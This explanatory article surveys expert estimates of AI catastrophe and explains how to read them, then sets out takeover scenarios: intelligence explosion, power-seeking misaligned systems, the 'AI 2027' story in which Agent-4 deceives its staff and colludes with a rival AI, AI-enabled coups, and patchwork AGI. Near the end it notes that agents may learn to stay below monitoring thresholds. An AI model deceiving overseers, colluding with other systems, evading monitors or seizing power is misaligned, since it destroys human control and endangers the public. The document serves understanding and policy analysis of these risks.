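# Expert views on how likely different AI risk scenarios are, and when they might occur

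## What is being asked when experts judge AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm in many ways, from filling public debate with falsehoods to ending human life. For more than a decade, researchers have asked experts how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might occur. Respondents include scientists who publish on AI, specialists in AI safety and policy, and forecasters who make predictions on many subjects. Their answers vary very widely. Some of the variation reflects disagreement about the future, but much of it arises because the questions cover different outcomes and time periods and require different types of answer.

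Two large surveys asked AI researchers different questions about risk, and their results can seem contradictory. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The median rose to 10% in the next wave, from December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and only about 3% named existential risk.

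Both results can be true of the same people. The 5% is a probability and the 3% is a share of respondents, so neither can be calculated from the other. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation as her top worry because she thinks fake videos are certain to appear in the next election. Another who gives extinction a 1% chance may name it as the top worry because so much is at stake.

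### Five kinds of answer

Most figures on AI risk belong to one of five kinds. The replies in the last column are made-up examples.

| Kind of answer | Example of a question | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an outcome | How likely is AI to cause human extinction before 2100? | 5% |
| Conditional probability of a cause | If AI does cause a catastrophe, how likely is it that deliberate misuse was the cause? | 40% |
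| Date | By what year is there an even chance that machines can do every task better than people? | 2045 |
| Rating of concern | How much concern does AI-made false information deserve? | "Substantial" |
| Top worry | What one thing most worries you about AI? | "Job losses" |

A probability means little without its time limit and its conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate with two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, but the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown comes first. Because the estimates differ in their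 time limits and conditions, they can't be used to rank the three men by pessimism. News coverage can also change a time limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has Hubinger's "within the next decade" in the body of the article but "this decade" in the summary at the top, which shortens ten years to three or four.

In some questions, respondents forecast how others will judge a matter instead of giving their own view of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had to correct its report of one result from LEAP, its long-term panel. The comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* attribute the error to this kind of "metaprediction" framing.

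A conditional probability takes the catastrophe as given and asks about its cause. To get the chance of a catastrophe caused by misuse, one multiplies:

P(catastrophe caused by misuse) = P(catastrophe) × P(misuse was the cause, given a catastrophe)

Suppose two experts both think that if an AI catastrophe happened, there is a 60% chance misuse would be the cause. One gives the catastrophe itself a 20% chance and the other gives it 1%. The first then puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by misuse at 12% and the second at 0.6%, a twentyfold difference despite their agreement about the cause.

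Surveys often ask the weaker question of which cause is most likely. With four causes on the list, the most likely one can account for only 30% of the probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models for a probability of catastrophe and, as a separate item, the most likely primary cause out of four. Because the respondents were language models, their answers are not direct evidence of expert opinion. In 28% of the combinations of model and setting, the chosen cause changed between runs of the same question.

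Ratings of concern let respondents mark everything as serious. More than half of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about six different scenarios. Questions about top worries limit how many items respondents can choose, so the percentages are almost inevitably low when the list is long. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts both judged probabilities and chose top concerns in a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. When they had to choose three top concerns, the leading item, weapons and cyberattacks, reached only 26.8%.

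Researchers disagree about which question format deserves more trust. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and unsure their views are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing of the extinction question. This is a fair complaint about wording, and Grace and colleagues partly share the worry. They gave differently worded versions to random subsets of their respondents, and the share who put at least 10% on outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the version. But an open question can also miss what researchers believe, because someone who would put extinction at 20% might mention only "deepfakes" in their answer.

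### Medians, means and dates

If nine experts put the probability of some disaster at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 50% and 70%, their median answer is 5% and their mean answer is about 17%. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by nine. Seven of the nine experts are below the mean because the two highest answers raise it. If those two experts had said 10% instead, the mean would fall to under 6% and the median would still be 5%.

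Answers in the real surveys are skewed in this way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 question whose median was 5%. A headline writer could accurately report either "5%" or "16%" from the same answers. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the high estimates of a more alarmed minority raise the mean.

A forecast of "50% by 2047" means that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2047 as to happen later or never. It doesn't mean that the forecaster expects the event in 2047 itself, and the same forecaster will usually give some chance to a much earlier date. For example, the 2023 forecast that Grace and colleagues compiled gave the same event a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

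The 2047 date comes from averaging probability curves, not from taking the median of thousands of individual guesses. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points, showing how the probability builds up over time. They then averaged the curves, and the average crosses 50% in 2047. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The format should not affect the answer, but those who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate and weighted them equally.

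With dates, too, a few extreme answers move the mean. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom first published in 2014. Respondents could choose any year from the present up to 5000, so the outliers were all late. Among participants from one conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, the median year for a 90% chance of human-level machines was 2080 and the mean was 2247.

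### What would count as the event

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. These are working definitions, and each survey tends to have its own. Several surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but define it differently. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", as quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Grace and colleagues set a much higher bar, defining it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their definition requires only that such machines be feasible, not that employers have adopted them.

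Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that it does, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. O'Donovan and colleagues gave no definition when they asked whether AGI was inevitable, so the 51% who agreed may have been thinking of quite different systems.

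The terms for harm vary at least as much. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. So a person who puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% may think that people would survive in most of those cases.

Catastrophic harm is a looser term. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harm to roughly 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, from which humanity could still recover. The Delphi panel's threshold was more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely it is that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by the end of 2050, and the median expert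 answered 62%. That is far higher than a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, but it is unremarkable given how much lower the threshold is.

### Who the experts are

Conference authors make up the largest samples. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at six venues, including the major machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. These researchers know how the systems work and how fast the field has moved. But Grace and colleagues note that they are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, and they may know little about the politics and economics that will shape what happens. They also may not be the people closest to the strongest systems. Portfolio reports that the leading companies now publish less at these venues, so the survey team thinks the 2024 wave probably under-represents their staff. O’Donovan and colleagues sampled more broadly,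 from people who had written online preprints, and so included scientists from other fields who only apply AI and social scientists who study it.

Researchers in AI safety and governance have spent the most time on how a catastrophe might unfold, so their views on its causes are worth hearing. Their probabilities call for caution, though, because people who think the danger is large are more likely to enter the field. A similar pattern appeared in an early survey by Müller and Bostrom. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that people working on general intelligence were the keenest to complete that survey and typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Only 29 of the survey's 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

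A survey of non-specialists illustrates how much self-selection can shift an estimate. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, attendees answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI authors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives other reasons for the gap, including altered wording and the two years between the surveys, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to self-selection.

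Specialists in risk and policy can judge how harm spreads through institutions and whether governments are likely to contain it, though many do not build AI systems. The Delphi panel included both these specialists and technical researchers. Anyone with two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions in the area qualified, and some panelists were recruited through a public self-nomination form.

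Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within months or a few years. They tend to be good at weighing evidence outside their own field and at not overclaiming. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, and some experts decline to give a number for that reason. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that in a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, one group replied that far too little is known for an estimate; a median leaves such people out.

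### Two accounts of how the harm would come

A scenario is a causal story that runs from starting conditions to a harmful outcome. A risk domain is a category of harm, such as misinformation or weapons, and may contain many scenarios. Grey and Segerie sort risks by cause into misuse, where people use AI to do harm; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended; and systemic risk, which arises from how AI becomes part of economies and institutions. They acknowledge that most real cases would mix these. For large-scale scenarios, experts are more deeply divided over how many actors it would take to cause the harm.

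On the centralised account, the greatest danger is that one AI system, or one group controlling such a system, gains decisive power. The system might be misaligned and escape its makers' control, or a small faction might use it to overrule everyone else.

On the distributed account, the most serious danger comes from interactions among many AI systems, firms and states, with none of them in control. Harm can result even if no individual system misbehaves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers it conceivable that AI could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

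The question that produced the 5% figure covers both accounts, because extinction and disempowerment count the same however they happen. Two researchers who both answer 5% may have entirely different scenarios in mind, and only a question about causes would reveal the difference.

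## The centralised account: one system or one group gains control

The centralised account grew out of a short passage in a 1965 article by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes Good's view that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but Good's argument doesn't depend on a date, so the missed forecast counts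 against his timing more than his reasoning.

Two later writers turned the passage into an account of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, called the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems "recursive self-improvement", and argued that the resulting AI would probably not care about human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a position a "decisive strategic advantage" if it was so strong that no other power, or group of powers, could stop its holder from doing as it pleased.

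Their argument has five steps, and each one depends on something that other researchers dispute.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI improves AI research | Each gain speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down |
| One project pulls ahead | Its lead grows faster than rivals can copy its work or catch up |
| Its system has goals that conflict with ours | Training fails to produce the intended goals, and nobody notices or fixes this in time |
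| Those goals favour acquiring power | The system plans over long periods and can act on its plans |
| No rival can stop it | Its superior thinking turns into superior power in the physical and political world |

The probability of the whole sequence is found by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 60% chance ends up at about 8%, while someone who gives each 90% ends up at 59%. So two people can disagree only mildly about each step and still be far apart on the conclusion. The product covers only this route, and a small group with an obedient AI system could seize power without the third and fourth steps.

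### AI that improves AI

Bostrom expresses the first step as a relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second, so doubling the effort doubles the rate only if the difficulty stays the same. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and the effort grows along with the system's ability.

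Bostrom thought recalcitrance (the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent) might also fall near human level. One last insight could make the rest of the system work, a machine that could read might absorb the internet quickly, and its owners could buy it far more hardware. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, he concluded that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months to years), though he did not rule out decades.

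The guide gives reasons to doubt this, and later evidence supports one of them. If a system could easily be made smarter by reading the internet or buying hardware, its developers would have done this long before it reached human level. Developers did train language models on much of the internet while the models were still plainly worse than people at most work.

The guide also gives an example of a weak feedback loop. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so Google's next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This effect is tiny, but it would be large if the product did nearly all the work of making its next version, which is what AI companies hope to achieve by automating research.

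Even then, an explosion requires each gain to come sooner than the last. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's capability takes 12 months, and every later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7 and the fourth about 6.1. An endless series like this has a finite sum:

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

On paper, capability passes every finite level within five years. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, because the problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. The doublings then take 12 months, 13.2, about 14.5 and so on, and the total time grows without limit. Capability keeps growing, but there is no date by which it has passed every finite level. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about four and a half years in the first case and sixteen in the second.

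Almost nobody takes the infinity in the mathematics literally. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces a similar model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. If AI systems did all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. In practice, chips need ever more labour and capital, and new factories take time to build.

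Ord's main point is that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to get from one system to its improved successor, shrinks towards zero. Shrinking doubling times are not enough. If every generation took six months, capability might double in the first, quadruple in the second and rise sixteenfold in the third. The doubling time would fall from six months to three to one and a half, but ten years would still contain only twenty generations, and twenty finite gains can't add up to infinity. Ord thinks generation times will hit a floor. Some improvements are very quick, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, but a better method of initial training takes months and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades.

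He sketches a more plausible course in which progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into steady growth at a much faster rate and finally levels off. This could still take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and could do so too fast for governments to respond.

### What the September 2026 paper claims

This reasoning is now common among people who build AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They report that many in the field expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution, based on the idea that AI could automate its own research.

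The most prominent recent statement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the company employees signed in a personal capacity.

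Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware takes time to manufacture. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

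OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small units of text that language models produce) per day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that would take a researcher one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimate of 20 million researchers, with a stated margin of error of ten times in either direction. The figure measures the size of the labour force, not how much faster research would go, because that many researchers would get in each other's way and might repeat each other's work.

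For the speed, they use an equation from the economics of innovation. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. Once AI systems do all the research, research labour (E) grows in proportion to the level of software (A). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up as software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and gradually slows if r is below 1.

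Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying numbers (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and find that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, a slightly larger cut than the 20% in the example above. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times faster than today, so a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

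These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1, which would mean no explosion. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. However, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would raise r. The calculation also starts from full automation and leaves out every other bottleneck. The five-week figure therefore shows what the loop could do if nothing else slowed it, although many things might.

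Computing power is perhaps the most important of these bottlenecks, because researchers need it to test ideas. Nobody knows yet whether their experiments must get larger as the leading models grow, but if so, the limited available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Data could also run short, because after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but in biology they may depend on slow experiments. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more.

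Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion fits the existing evidence. They say productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They give no probability for an explosion. The paper is best understood as an argument that governments should prepare for the possibility, and it supports that more modest claim fairly well.

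Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes a much earlier step in the argument. He has long held that language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence, because they learn too little from text about how the physical world works and can't plan reliably. He thinks making them bigger won't help and the field needs a different design.

Even if LeCun is right about the design, the first step could still happen. AI research is mostly digital work with clear measures of success, so a language model might become very good at it while remaining clumsy at much else. Chan and colleagues count entirely new approaches to AI among the software advances that automated researchers could make, and these could include the design LeCun wants. His objection is decisive only if language models stall before they can do most AI research. Ord raises a narrower worry. Much recent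 progress comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, and performance may level off on other tasks. An explosion might then produce a system that is superb at programming and mathematics but has only ordinary political judgement, which would weaken the case for the later steps.

### One project pulls ahead

The second step depends heavily on the first, as the doubling example shows. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, with each doubling 20% shorter than the last, but one is six months behind the other. Twelve months after the leader starts, it is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. At 54 months, it is more than eight times as capable, though still six months ahead. If every doubling took 12 months, the ratio would stay at 1.4. Ord gives this widening gap in capability as a reason to expect a winner-take-all contest, in which a lead of a few months becomes too large to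 overcome.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against this step since his debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He thinks progress comes from many small improvements spread across many firms, which copy, trade and build on each other's work. To gain control, one project would have to outgrow the rest of the world combined, and nothing like that has happened in most of economic history. *Superintelligence 6* also reports that he asks why the argument should apply to AI when it did not apply to earlier tools that help make better tools. Decades ago, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. Computers have helped engineers build better computers ever since, but no single laboratory has taken over the world.

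Chan and colleagues reply that chip-design software helps with part of a job that people still direct, while AI systems might take over a growing share of the whole job, so that each advance speeds up more of the process. This is a good answer to the point about earlier tools, but it doesn't address the point about copying. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology to other companies and countries could help preserve checks on power.

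AI capabilities have spread quickly so far. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. That is a small lead at today's pace, but if progress went ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, the leader would be ahead by 40 months' worth of present-day progress. Followers would also have AI systems doing research, however, and might copy faster. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might also keep its best systems for internal use, leaving rivals less to copy. The second step therefore depends on whether imitation speeds up as much as invention, which no one has measured under similar conditions.

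However, a gradual start doesn't make the outcome safe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people could make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). This is one person's judgement, but it is hard to attribute to a prior belief in sudden takeoff.

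### Conflicting goals and the pull towards power

On this account, a very capable system is dangerous only if it has the wrong goals. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a system could be very good at achieving almost any goal, including a pointless one, and would not adopt human values just because it was intelligent.

He then argues that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate goals. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, and for many tasks more money, computers and influence would improve its chances. In one of Bostrom's examples, engineers ask a machine to settle a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computing material to work on the answer. People die because they are in the way, even though the machine doesn't hate them or have human-like ambitions.

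Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that engineers train a modern AI system until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and that training can leave it with drives that produce the intended behaviour in the laboratory but not elsewhere. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt. They are much surer of this outcome than of when it would come.

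The comparison with evolution shows that training can miss its target, but not that it must, or that every miss would be fatal. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system, look inside it to some extent and retrain it. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that we may rationally assume we will solve the problem of unfriendly superintelligence. He accepts that some risk remains, but thinks fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay AI's benefits.

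Agar's confidence would be reasonable if there were time to learn from mistakes, but an intelligence explosion could remove that time. Ord points out that larger jumps in capability between models give society less chance to see the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrive. He also notes that a single misaligned system involved in research could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Chan and colleagues share this concern, and add that people who take less part in the research lose the expertise they would need to spot such a problem. But they allow that AI could also speed up safety research. The disagreement about this step is therefore partly about how hard it is to give AI the right goals and partly about how many attempts there will be.

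The incentive to seek power is strongest for a system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long time, and weak for one that translates a document and stops. Eric Drexler, an American technology theorist, has suggested that very advanced AI could take the form of many such limited services instead of one agent with plans of its own. Companies still have strong reasons to build agents, because a system that can run a long project without supervision is worth more to customers than one that needs instructions every few minutes. But a system can work on a project for weeks without trying to control the world. The fourth step therefore requires a further assumption about how far the system will go for its goal, and how readily it will break the limits its developers set.

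### Whether anyone could stop it

A misaligned system far ahead of its rivals would still have to turn its abilities into power. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this step of the argument, and much of the rest. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, which often means decades. Factories took many years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. They also object to treating intelligence as power. In their view, a system has the power that people and institutions give it, and they can limit this with ordinary safeguards, such as restricted access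 and human approval of important actions.

Their view is a strong argument against scenarios in which an AI system takes control of the world within days. It is weaker against the first step, because AI companies can use their own products without waiting for a hospital or a ministry to adopt them. Chan and colleagues accept much of the rest. They say that even AI systems that generally surpass people might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulation applies to the results.

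Experts still disagree about whether a system could cause enough harm before it met those delays. The speed of attack and defence differs a great deal between fields. In computer security, both can move at the speed of software and might keep pace with each other. Biology is less balanced. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to patients one at a time. A system could exploit that difference without transforming the economy, but it would need to escape its developers' control and gain access to the physical world through a laboratory or human helpers.

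Chan and colleagues warn that a state that expects a competitor to gain a decisive lead might threaten or take pre-emptive action. The belief that the fifth step is coming could therefore start a war even if that step is impossible.

### "AI 2027" as a story of all five steps

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027" in April 2025, which sets out the whole argument as a month-by-month story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models and stays close behind. Each generation of agents does more of the work of building the next, until the human researchers can barely follow what is happening. Staff find signs that the latest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and someone leaks the news. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to continue.

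The story has two endings. In the first, the committee fears losing to China and keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the government gives the successor increasing authority. The successor reaches a secret understanding with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the second ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and retrains its systems so that people can read their reasoning. Humans survive and prosper, but the small committee that controls the AI holds enormous power.

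The story makes the links between the steps easier to examine. In the first ending, competition doesn't protect anyone, because the committee hands over control out of fear of the rival, and the rival's AI joins the plot. Hanson's objection would have to address that possibility as well as the simpler one of a lone winner. But a story this detailed is certain to be wrong in many places, and each added event makes the exact sequence less likely even as it makes the story more vivid. It is useful for working out what would have to happen, but it is not evidence that those things will happen. Its authors have since changed their dates, though the title of a November 2026 update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), puts the explosion "in 2027 After All".

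### When a small group holds the controls

The second ending resembles the human version of the centralised account, in which the AI follows orders and the danger comes from the people giving them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this version in their 2025 report "AI-enabled coups". They start from the point that anyone who wants to seize a country has long needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and that these people can refuse. If AI systems replace enough of them, a leader no longer needs their consent.

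The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might build military and government AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. A company executive or a foreign spy might plant a secret loyalty in systems that others then adopt, so that the army's machines change sides when the plotter tries to take control. Or a few people at a leading developer might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone else can. This third route needs an AI lead like the one in the second step above. A head of state could begin with legal control of the armed forces and would need only modest superiority in AI.

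Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, reach a similar conclusion by considering an intelligence explosion. They argue that checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others, and that a fast enough explosion could give someone that advantage. A group with secret access might start by persuading a few key decision-makers, long before it controlled any robots.

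Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow offers some reassurance in the short term, because armies and civil services are slow to take up new technology and soldiers are harder to replace than programmers. It is less reassuring over a longer period, because a government could automate its functions one at a time for good reasons, such as cost and efficiency, and only later discover how few people could still refuse orders. Possible defences include AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, capable AI tools for courts and legislatures, and independent auditors who search for hidden loyalties before the state relies on a system.

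Technical progress affects the two versions of the centralised account differently. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce the danger of a rogue system, but would also give a would-be dictator more dependable AI. Experts who consider misalignment easy to solve may therefore still put a high probability on a takeover. Grey and Segerie class concentration of power as a systemic risk, alongside mass unemployment, which can obscure the fact that it can end with a single group in command. Measures against one version can also make the other more likely. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow automated AI research, but warn that this power, if badly designed, could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

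## The distributed account: harm from many systems together

Spreading AI among many developers would make it harder for any one of them to take over, but according to the distributed account, it would not make the world safe. Supporters make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that general capability may first appear in a network of AI systems, none of which has it alone. The second is that AI systems may do harm through their interactions, even if each works as intended. The third is that people may gradually lose control of their societies without any AI system attacking them.

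None of these claims implies the others. A network of specialised systems could match people at every task and still be quite safe. Trading programs with nothing close to general intelligence can crash a market. And if people handed over their decisions to copies of one company's model, they would gradually lose control, but not to a diverse network.

### General capability in a network

Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, set out the idea of many limited services and called it Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task for a customer, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. AI development is also a set of such tasks, including gathering data, proposing designs, training and testing. As developers automate these tasks, they can produce new services faster. If a customer needs something no existing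 service can do, the development services build one that can. The collection is then general, because it can learn to do any task, even though no single service can.

In this model, AI could greatly speed up AI research without any one system improving itself. Drexler did not mean the model as a forecast of disaster, though he recognised that people could request harmful services.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies a similar idea to the AI agents that companies now deploy. It defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task humans can routinely do. A "patchwork AGI" would be a group of agents that meets this definition together although no member meets it alone. In the paper's example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the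 revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone. To count as AGI, the group would have to manage this across nearly everything people do.

For general capability to emerge from a network of agents, the agents would need different skills or tools, and ways to find each other and communicate, which is why Tomašev and colleagues emphasize shared technical standards. Agents would also have to be cheap for businesses to use, or the network would stay too sparse. The researchers expect demand for specialists because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs. General capability might build up slowly as agents gain skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a much better program for dividing up work. It might also depend on people, if the agents set the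 goals and hire humans for narrow or physical tasks.

This could happen without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that stay closely connected.

The hypothesis also requires the abilities of single models to remain uneven long enough for a network to reach AGI first. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models at the time could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In May 2026 METR, the research group behind that measurement, estimated the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If this progress continues, a single model may reach AGI first. Tomašev and colleagues think society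 will need safeguards for groups of agents in either case, and propose four layers of them, built around a controlled market in which agents trade and work together.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents have a verified owner, pay a deposit that they lose if they do harm, and must pause if activity spikes | The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every link to that world is a possible way out |
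| Safety of each agent | Resistance to malicious instructions; a reliable off switch | Safety checks cost time and money, so less safe agents may undercut safer ones |
| Monitoring | Human overseers, automatic alarms and constant testing for weaknesses | Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold |
| Regulation | Liability rules, compulsory insurance, taxes on excessive computing power | When many agents contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible |

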